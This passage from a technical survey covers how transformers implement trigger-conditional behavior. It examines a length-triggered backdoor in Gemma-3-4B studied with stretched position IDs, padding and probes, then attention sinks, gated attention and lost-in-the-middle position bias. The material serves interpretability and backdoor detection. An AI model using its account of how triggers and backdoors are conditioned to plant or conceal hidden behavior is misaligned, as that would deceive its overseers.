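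In such a model, distance alone can change which layers are able to attend directly to a trigger. Marin's model has 36 layers with a window of 2,048 tokens and 12 that attend to the whole input. If the trigger is just before the reply, a head in any of the 48 layers can attend to it directly. If it is 10,000 tokens back, only heads in the 12 full-range layers can. The windowed layers could still relay the signal through intermediate tokens, but that would take at least five steps.

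Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has no positional encoding in any layer. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka calls it the first such frontier-level model he knows of. In 69 of its 93 layers, ordinary attention is replaced by a fixed-size state that the model updates token by token. According to the developers of SGLang, software for running language models, these updates implicitly supply information about position. The successor, K3.1 Pro, keeps those 69 layers. In the other 24, a learned component selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each query, so an early trigger reaches a head there directly only if that component selects it. Neither model uses position IDs, so experiments that edit them are impossible.

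### When the length of the input is the condition

In models that use position IDs, an experimenter can change a token's position without changing the text, in a system prompt or an ordinary input. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used position IDs to study a backdoored version of Gemma-3-4B. The model sorts news articles into categories, but when the input has at least 90 tokens, it answers "World" regardless of the topic. No word or phrase triggers this, so the researchers had to find out which aspect of length the model responds to.

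They first took articles of 30 to 60 tokens, too short to activate the backdoor, and changed only the position IDs. The firing rate is the share of inputs for which the model answered "World":

| Change to position IDs | Firing rate |
|---|---|
| None | 24.2% |
| Add 40 to every ID | 24.2% |
| Add 80 to every ID | 24.2% |
| Multiply every ID by 2 | 81.7% |
| Multiply every ID by 3 | 100% |

The figure of 24.2% matches the normal share of "World" articles in the dataset, so the model was simply classifying the short articles, and the backdoor was not firing on a quarter of them. Adding a constant to the position IDs left this rate exactly the same, as the RoPE formula predicts. The result could hardly have been different for a model that takes position only from RoPE, so it mainly checks that the model has no separate access to absolute IDs.

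Stretching the position IDs is much more informative. In a 90-token input, the first and last tokens are 89 positions apart. Doubling the IDs increases that distance to 118 for a 60-token article, but only to 58 for a 30-token article. Tripling them increases it to 87 even for the 30-token article. The firing rate rose from partial with doubling to complete with tripling. Each article kept the same words and number of tokens, so larger distances between tokens are enough to activate the behavior.

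Stretching also puts neighboring words two or three positions apart, which disrupts any head that attends to the previous token. That disruption, rather than length, might make the model default to one category. Running the same stretched articles through a clean model would test for this. Another useful test would be to compress the IDs of a long article and see whether the backdoor stops firing. As with patching and ablation, showing that stretched distances are sufficient doesn't show that they are necessary in a naturally long input, where the number of tokens also grows.

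Wen and colleagues also tested whether masked padding would count toward input length. They placed 50 dummy tokens before or after a 50-token article and masked them so that no other token could attend to them. The backdoor fired 26.7% of the time whether the padding came before the article, came after it, or was left out, compared with 100% of the time on real 100-token articles. Although the padded inputs were also 100 tokens long, the backdoor responded only to tokens that take part in attention.

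Finally, they looked for the length signal inside the network. At every layer, they trained a linear probe on the last token's vector to separate inputs of at least 90 tokens from inputs of at most 65, with 100 examples of each. They scored each probe by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen long input a higher score than a randomly chosen short one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

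In the backdoored model, the AUC was 1.0 at every layer. In a clean model trained on the same news task, length was also easy to read in the early layers, but the AUC fell to 0.90 by layer 34. Wen and colleagues conclude that the backdoored model preserves information that a clean model partly discards as it computes a category. An AUC of 0.90 is still a strong signal, so finding length in a model's vectors is not evidence of a backdoor. A signal that stays undiminished through the last layers is at most a reason to look closer. The probe also does not identify the heads that measure length.

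This backdoor has no condition position in the ordinary sense, because its condition is the length of the whole input. A search for suspicious words would find nothing, since any article triggers the backdoor once it is long enough. Patching is also awkward, because the tokens of a long and a short input do not line up. Stretched position IDs avoid this problem by producing a triggered and an untriggered run with identical tokens. A defender without stretched position IDs would have to vary input length without changing the meaning, and watch for a sudden change in the model's answers.

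## Attention sinks, and what a head does when its condition is absent

Most inputs do not meet the condition of a conditional behavior. On those inputs, an attention head that serves the behavior should add little or nothing to the residual stream, but softmax makes that difficult. The attention weights must sum to one, and Lee (2025) points out in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* that softmax never gives any token a weight of exactly zero. A head therefore always attends to something. Many heads put most of their attention on a token that has little to do with the text, usually the first one. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

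A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, so attending to a sink has little effect if the sink's value vector is small. Suppose a head gives the sink a score of 5 and 100 other tokens a score of 0. The exponentials are 148.4 for the sink and 1 for each other token, so the sink gets 148.4 / 248.4, or about 60% of the attention. If one of the 100 tokens becomes a trigger with a score of 9, its exponential is 8,103 and it gets about 97% of the attention. The sink's share then falls to 1.8%, even though its score is still 5.

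| Sink score | Other tokens | Trigger present | Sink's share | Trigger's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | No | 60% | – |
| 5 | 100 | Yes | 1.8% | 97% |
| 10 | 100 | No | 99.5% | – |
| 10 | 100 | Yes | 73% | 27% |
| 5 | 10,000 | No | 1.5% | – |
| 5 | 10,000 | Yes | 0.8% | 44% |

The sink's score works like a threshold. Raising it to 10 reduces the head's output when the trigger is absent, but it also greatly reduces the attention the trigger gets when present. A longer prompt reduces attention to both the sink and the trigger. The trigger's position makes no difference in this example, though in a real model the positional encoding could change the trigger's score.

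Real heads behave similarly. One head in Gemma 7B attends to the immediately preceding token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, measured this head's value vectors and found that the first token had the shortest and the apostrophe the longest. They compare the head to an if-else statement. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes another, which Guo and colleagues found in Llama 2-7B in 2024. That head attends to many different tokens in computer code but only to the first token in Wikipedia text, so its condition is a property of the whole input.

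### How large sinks are

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, found that 46.7% of attention in a 15-billion-parameter model went to the first token, averaged over all layers, and 83% in layer 21. Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of attention went to the first token in Llama 3.1 405B on a typical prompt. The first token in that model is a special start token, which many models place before every text.

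*Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), defines a sink as a token that both receives heavy attention and carries little information. The first token can meet this definition, as can punctuation and other delimiters.

The first token's share of attention depends on the length of the input. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained models of about one million parameters. In their standard model, the first token's share fell from 31.6% at 96 tokens to 12.6% at 768 tokens. But it rose from about 30 times to 97 times what the token would get if attention were split evenly.

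The term "attention sink" dates from 2023, when Xiao and colleagues were trying to let models generate text indefinitely with limited memory. The obvious method was to discard the oldest stored keys and values. As Rizwan and colleagues recount, perplexity jumped by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens were gone, and keeping just four of them prevented this.

### How the first token becomes a sink

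The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so every head passes on that token's value vector unmixed, while later tokens receive mixtures. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that mixing reduces variance. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens whose values vary independently, the mixture's standard deviation is a tenth of a single value's. In Llama-2-7B, the variance of the heads' outputs fell sharply after the first position.

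Li and colleagues then traced how the network amplifies this gap. A few MLP neurons in an early layer, called "super neurons", have unusually large weights. They respond strongly to the first token and hardly at all to later ones, and they write their output into a few coordinates of the residual stream. By the next layer, the first token's largest coordinate was about 260 times the average. Its key vector therefore pointed in a nearly fixed direction that matched the queries of many heads, and the sink appeared abruptly at that layer.

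Li and colleagues turned the token at index 10 into a sink by stopping it from attending to earlier tokens and, separately, by amplifying how far its attention output deviated from the average. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not create a sink, so a longer vector alone was not enough.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a similar process in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* as a two-block circuit, where a block is a layer with attention and an MLP. They measured the sink rate, the share of heads that give the first token more than 30% of their attention. Removing the start token from Llama 3.1 8B lowered the rate from 93.7% to 89.4% over all layers. From the third layer on, the two rates were almost identical, 95.4% and 95.35%, so the sink had formed again on the ordinary token that now came first.

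Their explanation uses the length of the attention output. Suppose all value vectors have length 1 and the same cosine similarity $\alpha$ to a common direction. If a head mixes them with weights $p_i$, the expected squared length of its output $c$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|c\|^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

At the first token, the only attention weight is 1, so the output has length 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and attention spread evenly over 64 tokens, the length falls to about 0.51. In Llama 3.1 8B, Peng and colleagues measured a drop from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 at index 64. They think MLPs detect this difference and turn it into a large vector with a fixed direction. This explanation is in some tension with Li and colleagues' finding that extra length alone does not create a sink, so it is still unclear what the MLPs respond to.

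GPT-2 uses a different cue. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced its sink to the learned embedding for the first position. GPT-2 also adds a fixed vector, or bias, to each query:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q + b_Q$$

The score $q_i \cdot k_j$ therefore includes the term $b_Q \cdot k_j$, which is the same for every token that attends to position $j$. The first-layer MLP turns the first position's embedding into a vector with a few very large coordinates, and the key matrix maps those coordinates onto the direction of the bias. Every later token then gives the first position a high score. Interventions on 300 texts of 40 tokens support this account:

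| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Blank out the first token's word embedding | 56.1% |
| Replace the first position's embedding with the second's | 1.7% |
| Swap the MLP's versions of those two position signals | 3.5% |
| Set all query biases to zero | 25.1% |
| Zero the key weights for the three largest coordinates | 36.7% |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 56.3% |

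In all three accounts, an early MLP turns a signal that a token is first into a few large coordinates, and the queries of later heads match the resulting key. That signal comes from the causal mask in Llama and from a learned position embedding in GPT-2. GPT-2 also has a causal mask, but the mask alone sustains almost no sink there. In Mistral 7B, removing the start token cut the sink rate from 87.5% to 1.9%, so the sink depends on that particular token. Peng and colleagues attribute this dependence to training with a sliding window, which puts the first token out of reach in long texts.

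Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that sinks also develop in other models that lack query biases, MLPs or positional encodings. They conclude that training can build a sink from whatever parts are available, so a fix aimed at one model's circuit may fail in another.

The layer at which a sink forms can also vary between prompts. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) looked for the first layer in which at least half the heads gave the first token more than 30% of their attention. In Qwen3, this was layer 3 for 10 prompts and layer 7 for 40. The largest activation jumped abruptly at layer 6 in both groups, too late to explain the sinks at layer 3. A head in layer 5 might therefore have a strong sink available on one prompt and not on another.

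### What models gain from sinks

Sinks may keep tokens from becoming too similar. Every attention layer mixes information between tokens, and Lee compares repeated mixing to stirring paint until all the colors merge. Barbero and colleagues argue that deep models need to limit this, and that attention to the sink does so. They bound how much a small change to token $i$ at the input can affect token $j$ at the last layer $L$:

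$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_j^{L}}{\partial x_i^{0}} \right\rVert \le C^{L} \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar a^{(L)} \cdots \bar a^{(1)}$$

Here $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change. Each $\bar a$ is the attention weight along one step of a path, summed over heads, with an allowance for the residual connection. If a sink takes 80% of the attention in every head, 20% is left for other tokens. A change that must cross between tokens twice then keeps at most 4% of the weight. The sink cannot pass the change on, because the first token never attends to later tokens.

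Barbero and colleagues tested this in Gemma 7B by changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best". The effect spread much further through the network when they removed the start token. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model relies on the start token and removing it could disrupt the model in other ways. If their argument is right, sinks should also be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and they found both.

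This damping doesn't necessarily weaken a trigger. The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, but a trigger can change them. In the worked example, the trigger raises its share of the attention from 0.4% to 97%.

Rizwan and colleagues' experiment links sinks more directly to idle heads. When they trained a model to predict the next token at every position, 31.6% of attention went to the first token. When they trained the same design only on the final answer, 4.9% did, and the model retrieved facts roughly as well. A model trained only on the answer has few positions where a head must produce an output but has nothing useful to retrieve. However, the models were tiny, and the first token's share of attention in those trained on every position ranged from 8.9% to 45.5% between training runs.

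### A theorem about trigger-conditional tasks

Ran-Milo proved that some conditional behaviors cannot work without a sink in a softmax transformer. The task uses a sequence that begins with a start token and contains one trigger at a random position $j$. Three coordinates of each token's vector mark whether it is the start token, the trigger or an ordinary token. The others hold random content, except in the start token, where they are zero. The model has to output

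$$y^{(i)} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{j-1}\displaystyle\sum_{k=2}^{j} x^{(k)} & \text{if } i = j \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At the trigger, it averages all the tokens so far except the start token. Everywhere else, before and after the trigger, it outputs nothing.

The first theorem concerns a model with one softmax attention layer. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if the model's worst-case error is low enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ it gives the start token (the sink) at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention at every position except the trigger's. As the error approaches zero, the sink receives essentially all the attention at those positions.

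A sequence of three tokens (the start token, an ordinary token $z$ and the trigger) shows why. The start token can attend only to itself and has to output zero, so its value vector must be close to zero. The output at $z$ must also be zero, so if the head gave $z$ half of its attention there, the value vector of $z$ would have to be close to zero too. But the trigger has to output the average of $z$ and itself. If the head had erased the content of $z$, two sequences with different versions of $z$ would produce nearly the same output at the trigger, even though the correct answers differ. The full proof also rules out the trigger's own value vector making up the difference. The head therefore has to keep the value of $z$ and put its attention on the start token until the trigger arrives.

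The result is weaker for models with several layers. At least one layer must have a strong sink at some position other than the start and the trigger, but the theorem does not determine which layer. Ran-Milo's experiments with 16-token sequences match both results. One-layer models put almost all their attention on the start token at every non-trigger position. In a four-layer model with four heads per layer, most heads developed sinks, but one head in the last layer put almost no attention on the start token.

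ReLU attention provides the control. It replaces the exponential with a function that turns negative scores into zero, and it does not force the weights to sum to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\; q_i \cdot k_j)}{\max(i-1,\,1)}$$

In ReLU attention, when every score is zero or below, every weight is zero and so is the output. Ran-Milo constructed a ReLU model that solves the task exactly with no attention to the start token, and trained ReLU models did not develop sinks either. The requirement that weights sum to one therefore forces the sink. Sparsemax and entmax, two alternatives to softmax, keep that requirement. As *From Attention Masks to Inert Zero-Vector Tokens* (2026) explains, they can give individual tokens zero weight, but not all of them at once.

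The task resembles a backdoor because the behavior is off by default and turns on when a trigger appears. The trigger can appear anywhere, so the one-layer result does not depend on its position. But recognizing the trigger is much easier than in a real model, because a single coordinate identifies it. The Latin trigger phrase in Gaperon is nine tokens long, and the model has to combine them.

The toy model also acts only at the trigger and has to do nothing afterward. This most closely resembles the Gaperon experiments in which the trigger ended the prompt, so the trigger's last token was also the decision position. When the trigger comes early, the last token of the prompt has to retrieve the signal from a distance, so the model has to use the signal at some position after the trigger.

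The proof also depends on the averaging, because that requires the head to be able to pass on the content of ordinary tokens. A head that only had to report the trigger could give every ordinary token a value vector of zero. It could then spread its attention over those tokens without producing any output, so it would not need a sink. The theorem therefore does not show that every backdoor requires a sink. It applies better to heads that also process ordinary text, such as several heads in Gaperon that matter for its trigger and also help choose the ordinary output language.

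### Why attention maps do not locate a behavior

An attention map shows how much each token attends to every other token. Su and colleagues report that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often gets the largest share of attention in 98% of heads. Many of those heads may be idle, so someone using the map to look for the source of a behavior could easily overestimate the first token's importance.

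Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the token's value vector gives a better measure of the token's contribution. If a sink gets 60% of the attention and its value vector has length 0.1, it contributes a vector of length 0.06. A token with 5% of the attention and a value vector of length 4 contributes one of length 0.2, more than three times as long, although the token would barely be visible on the attention map.

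Some sinks do contribute to the head's output. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds of sink that look alike in the attention maps of vision transformers. In one, the sink's value vector was less than a fifth of the usual length, so the head added almost nothing. In the other, which they call broadcasting, the value vector had a normal length and the head added nearly the same vector to every position.

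Setting the sink's value to zero made little difference for idle sinks but substantially changed the model's final representations for broadcasting ones. Blocking attention to the sink was disruptive in both cases, because softmax then gives the sink's share to other tokens. In the worked example without a trigger, blocking the sink would raise each ordinary token's share from 0.4% to 1%. If the sink's value is zero, this would make the head's output about 2.5 times as large. Blocking attention to an idle sink may therefore switch the head on instead of removing an influence.

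Broadcasting is more limited from the first position in a causal language model. A fixed start token attends only to itself, so its vectors are the same in every prompt and cannot carry information about whether a trigger appears later. A sink at a later position can carry that information if the trigger comes before it. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent evidence that sinks in vision-language models encode global information that affects the output.

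Comparing a head's attention with and without the trigger is more informative than examining a single attention map. If attention moves from the sink to the trigger, the head is a good candidate for patching or ablation. The ablation has to use prompts that contain the trigger, because the head is idle on ordinary text and disabling it there changes little. A trigger at the start of the prompt is harder to study in models without a start token, such as Qwen, because the trigger's first token can become the sink.

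### Gated attention and other designs

Gated attention gives a head an explicit way to produce nothing. Qiu and colleagues multiplied the output of the attention calculation, $Y$, by a gate computed from the vector $X$ at the current position:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(X W_\theta)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. A gate near zero silences the head wherever its attention goes. They compared several versions in the 15-billion-parameter model:

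| Gate | Attention to the first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| Separate gate for each number in each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| One gate for each head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| Same gates shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| Gate on the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| Separate gates that cannot fall below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

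The sink almost disappeared only when each head had its own gate, the gate depended on the attending token, and the gate could close. A gate on the value vectors depends on the attended token, so it cannot silence a head for one query and leave it active for another. Gating the values removed most of the very large activations but left a substantial sink, which is further evidence that sinks do not require these activations.

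Gating made little difference to performance at 32,000 tokens, the length used in training. After Qiu and colleagues extended the models to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on RULER, a test of long-context abilities, and the ungated model scored 31.7. The researchers suggest that the ungated model's sinks adapted poorly to the change in positional encoding.

In a gated model, the gate value rather than the attention map shows whether a head is idle, because a head could attend strongly to a trigger while a closed gate blocks its output. The gate value depends on the current position's vector before the head has attended to anything in that layer, so the gate cannot open in response to a trigger early in the sequence unless a previous layer has brought the trigger's information to that position. A head that detects distant triggers may therefore have to keep its gate open, and would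 still need a sink or small value vectors to keep its output small when no trigger is present.

Gating can reduce attention sinks only if the gate learns to close. Rizwan and colleagues found no clear reduction of the sink in their tiny models, where gates were more open on average (0.686, compared with 0.116 in Qiu and colleagues' model). In a vision transformer, Fesser and colleagues found that gating eliminated idle sinks but also changed how the model shared information, raising the number of broadcasting sinks from 0.09 to 3.80 per image.

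Another design adds a learned sink score to each head's softmax, which takes up attention but adds nothing to the head's output. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that this score absorbed most of the excess attention in some heads, while in others the first token remained the main sink. The final model does not use it.

Li and colleagues removed sinks from models with 152 million parameters in two ways. Replacing softmax with sigmoid attention, whose weights need not sum to one, slowed training and raised the final loss. Rescaling each head's output to a standard length lowered the validation loss from 2.78 to 2.74. This rescaling also enlarges outputs that were close to zero, so a head can no longer contribute almost nothing just by attending to a token with a small value vector. The lower loss suggests that small models don't need this way of turning a head off.

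Peng and colleagues instead helped models form a first-token sink earlier in training. Their two methods improved on a standard transformer and performed about as well as gated attention. Sinks and gates may therefore solve the same problem. Removing one without providing the other is risky, and Ran-Milo expects that penalizing attention to the first token could make a model form its sink elsewhere.

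Models without softmax attention may also have sinks. Ran-Milo cites earlier work that found none in Mamba, which processes text with a running state. But *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports one, using a measure of how strongly each token influences later ones. The first token's share of this influence grew with depth and dominated the last layers.

Removing a sink also does not guarantee that a model will use all parts of its input equally well. In Rizwan and colleagues' small models, the size of the sink changed independently of the difference in recall between early and late facts, though both varied widely between training runs.

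## Why the middle of a context has less influence

Language models have often used information at the start or end of a long input better than information in the middle. This is a form of position bias, a model's tendency to be influenced more by some parts of its input than others. If conditional behaviors follow the same pattern, a trigger or instruction in the middle should affect the reply less reliably. The gap between the middle and the ends has shrunk on many tests since researchers first described it, and they still disagree about how much of it comes from the architecture and how much from training.

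### The 2023 finding and its standing in 2026

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues named the pattern "lost in the middle". They gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, high when the document came first or last and lower in between. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) lists GPT-3.5 and Claude among the models with severe drops. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the drop for GPT-3.5 could exceed 20 points.

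Li and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models, up to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. Each question came with 20 documents, and the one with the answer was 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th. In English, the gap between a model's best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and between 2.1 and 3.5 points for the other seven. Most models' scores still formed a faint U-shape. But a gap of 2.1 points amounts to about ten of the 500 questions, and chance would produce some gap between the best and worst of five scores. The other 19 documents were chosen at random, so they were probably easy to rule out. Some gaps were larger in other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic.

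Reasoning before answering flattened the curve further. The researchers examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. On about two-thirds of them, the model without reasoning failed to reconcile conflicting documents or missed the most relevant one.

The strongest models also do well on much longer inputs. In OpenAI's MRCR test, a long conversation contains several similar items, and the model has to reproduce a particular one, such as the second poem about tapirs (an example from LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*). OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that on the version with eight similar items, Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of 512,000 to one million. The perfect score means that accuracy did not drop in the middle of the shorter inputs. For the longer inputs, even if every error concerned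 an item in the middle third, accuracy there would be about 89%, assuming that the items were evenly spread. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 73.8% on the longer inputs, so its accuracy could have been much lower in the middle than elsewhere.

The disadvantage of the middle also appears on a different kind of task. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put a grade-school math problem in the middle or at the end of a long prompt and filled the rest with other text. The table gives the percent accuracy of four recent models on prompts of about 8,000 tokens. In the last column, the problem appeared in both places.

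| Model | Among solved problems: end | Among solved problems: middle | Among unsolved problems: end | Among unsolved problems: middle | Among unsolved problems: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 98 | 98 | 100 | 64 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 98 | 100 | 68 | 96 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 96 | 98 | 98 | 78 | 98 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 98 | 90 | 100 | 44 | 100 |

Each figure comes from only 50 problems, but the drops when the surrounding problems were unsolved are too large to be noise. A second copy in the middle helped less than a copy at the end, so repetition alone does not explain the recovery. Longer prompts hurt some models much more. At 64,000 tokens, the older MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of problems placed at the end and 8% of those placed in the middle, even though the surrounding problems came with solutions. Its accuracy did not drop when the surrounding text was ordinary prose.

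The surrounding text may matter because the models often solved the wrong problem. In the five older models that Zhang and colleagues tested, 76% of wrong answers in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% at the end. A person given a page of unsolved problems might also assume they should solve the last one, so part of the drop may reflect confusion about the task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate this confusion from an effect of position. They also did not test the start of the prompt, so their results cannot show a full U-shape.

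Standing instructions may behave differently. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) placed a rule at five positions in a file that a coding agent always has in its context. The study found no evidence of a U-shaped relationship between the rule's position and how often the agent followed it (p = 0.94), although it could have missed a small one.

The U-shape has therefore almost disappeared when strong models look up a fact among unrelated documents. The middle is still a weak position for a task surrounded by similar tasks, even in prompts of 8,000 tokens. A Latin trigger in English text is probably closer to the fact lookup, because the surrounding text doesn't resemble it, while an instruction among many other instructions is closer to the task among similar tasks.

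### A four-token example

The architecture alone can produce a U-shape, and four tokens are enough to show how. Suppose that every attention head spreads its attention evenly over the tokens available to it, and ignore the MLPs, which do not move information between positions. Row $i$ of the matrix $M$ shows how the new vector at position $i$ mixes the old ones:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & 0 \\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 \end{pmatrix}$$

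After one layer, each token contributes a quarter of the last position's vector. In the second layer, the last position again averages four vectors, but they are now mixtures themselves. Token 1 makes up all of the first, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth. Its total influence is

$$\tfrac14\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14\right) \approx 0.52$$

Token 4 appears only in the fourth vector, so its influence is ¼ × ¼, or about 0.06. Tokens 2 and 3 have influences of 0.27 and 0.15. Early tokens have more influence because the causal mask gives them more routes to the last position. Token 1 can reach it through any of the other tokens, while token 4 can reach it only through itself.

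A real transformer also has residual connections, which carry each position's existing vector forward. If each layer takes half its result from the old vector and half from attention, its matrix is $N = \tfrac12 I + \tfrac12 M$, where the identity matrix $I$ leaves every vector as it was. Two layers give

$$N^2 = \tfrac14\left(I + 2M + M^2\right)$$

The three terms correspond to paths that skip attention in both layers, pass through it once, or pass through it twice. Only the last token can reach the last position without attention, so the first term adds only to that token's influence. Its influence rises to ¼(1 + 2 × ¼ + 1/16), or about 0.39, and the influences of the four tokens now form a U-shape.

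The same calculation for deeper networks shows how much depends on the share that attention contributes in each layer:

| Layers | Attention's share of each layer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 24 | 50% | 0.997 | 0.003 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 24 | 10% | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

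With 24 layers and a share of 50%, the first token has nearly all the influence. Lowering the share to 10% restores the U-shape, though the first token still has more influence than the last. Residual connections can therefore preserve the last token's influence in a deep model only if each layer's attention makes a fairly small change.

### Three theories of the U-shape

In February 2025, Wu and colleagues analyzed transformers without residual connections by treating the causal mask as a graph, with an arrow from each token to every token that can attend to it. If we trace influence backward from the last position, each layer leads either to the same token or to an earlier one, and a path that reaches the first token stays there. Softmax never gives an available token a weight of exactly zero, so some influence moves to earlier tokens in every layer. They prove that, with enough layers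 and bounded weights, all of it ends up at the first token. A sliding window slows this process but does not stop it.

Positional encodings can work against this drift. With ALiBi's distance penalty of slope $m$, Wu and colleagues find that a token $x$ positions back has a cumulative influence proportional, up to constant factors, to

$$\binom{t+x}{x}\, e^{-mx}$$

Here $t$ is the number of layers after the first. The binomial coefficient counts the routes through the layers, and this count grows with distance, while the exponential reduces the weight of distant tokens. Their product is greatest at about $x = t/(e^m - 1)$. With $m = 0.05$, the peak is about 20 tokens back in a two-layer model and about 600 tokens back in a 32-layer one. In a long text, the curve therefore peaks between the two ends, the opposite of a U-shape. The RoPE formula has a similar form but much weaker decay.

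Trained models do not show the collapse onto the first token that the theorem predicts, and Wu and colleagues left this discrepancy as an open problem. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, which first appeared in February 2026, resolve it by including residual connections. They describe layer $t$ by the matrix

$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\, I + \lambda_t A^{(t)}$$

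$A^{(t)}$ describes how attention mixes the positions, and $\lambda_t$ is attention's share of the layer's result, as in the table above. Multiplying the matrices for all layers gives each token's influence on the last position. If later positions on average attend further toward the end than earlier ones do, the causal mask shifts influence toward the start with each added layer, while stronger residual connections and a positional encoding that favors nearby tokens shift it toward the end. Together, these effects often produce a U-shape, but not always.

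As layers are added without limit, all influence goes to the first token if the sum of the shares $\lambda_t$ is infinite. If the sum is finite, every token keeps some influence on its own position. The 24-layer rows of the table show the same dependence on the sum in a finite network, with shares that add up to 12 in one case and 2.4 in the other.

Herasimchyk and colleagues calculate each layer's share from the lengths of the vectors involved:

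$$\lambda_t = \frac{\|X^{(t)}\| + \|\text{Attn}(X^{(t-1)})\| - \|X^{(t-1)}\|}{2\,\|X^{(t)}\|}$$

Suppose the residual stream has length 10 and attention adds a vector of length 2 at a right angle to it. The new length is about 10.2, and the share is 2.2 / 20.4, or about 11%.

They then compared the theory with measurements from ten models. To measure a token's influence, they calculated how much a tiny change in its embedding would alter the probability of the predicted next token, and averaged this over many texts. They scored each of the theory's predictions by how far its influence would have to move, as a fraction of the text's length, to match the measured curve. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance was 0.62 without residual connections, 0.60 with a fixed share of one half, and 0.09 with the calculated shares. In all 24 tests across six models, the theory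 also correctly predicted which end of the text would gain influence when they strengthened or weakened attention.

The shares come from trained models, so this is strong evidence about influence in those models, but it does not establish that the architecture alone causes the U-shape. For models with ALiBi, the researchers removed all content from the attention scores, leaving only the mask and the distance penalty. They could not do this for RoPE without also removing its positional signal, so the RoPE predictions use average attention patterns from the trained model.

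Chowdhury makes this objection, calling the February theory "partially circular". His own paper, from March 2026, claims that the U-shape exists before any training. When the weights are random, queries and keys are unrelated, so attention is spread almost evenly and each layer acts approximately like the matrix $N$ in the four-token example. For a long text, let $x$ run from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. After $H$ layers without residual connections, the influence at $x$ is

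$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln \frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

Every position has equal influence in a one-layer transformer, but with more layers, influence rises steeply toward the start of the context. Residual connections add a spike in influence at the last token.

Chowdhury tested this on an untrained version of Qwen2-0.5B, which has 24 layers, with inputs of 2,048 tokens. The predicted and measured curves ranked positions almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. Removing RoPE made almost no difference. Training deepened the U-shape, raising the ratio between the highest and lowest influence from about 100 to about 1,000. It also added sharp local peaks where one document ended and another began.

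Chowdhury's description of the middle as a dead zone, whose influence shrinks with the factorial of depth, applies only to paths that pass through attention in every layer. For 24 layers, the factorial term 1/23! is about 4 × 10⁻²³, while the measured low point was about a hundredth of the peak. Paths that skip attention in most layers evidently carry far more influence from the middle than these do.

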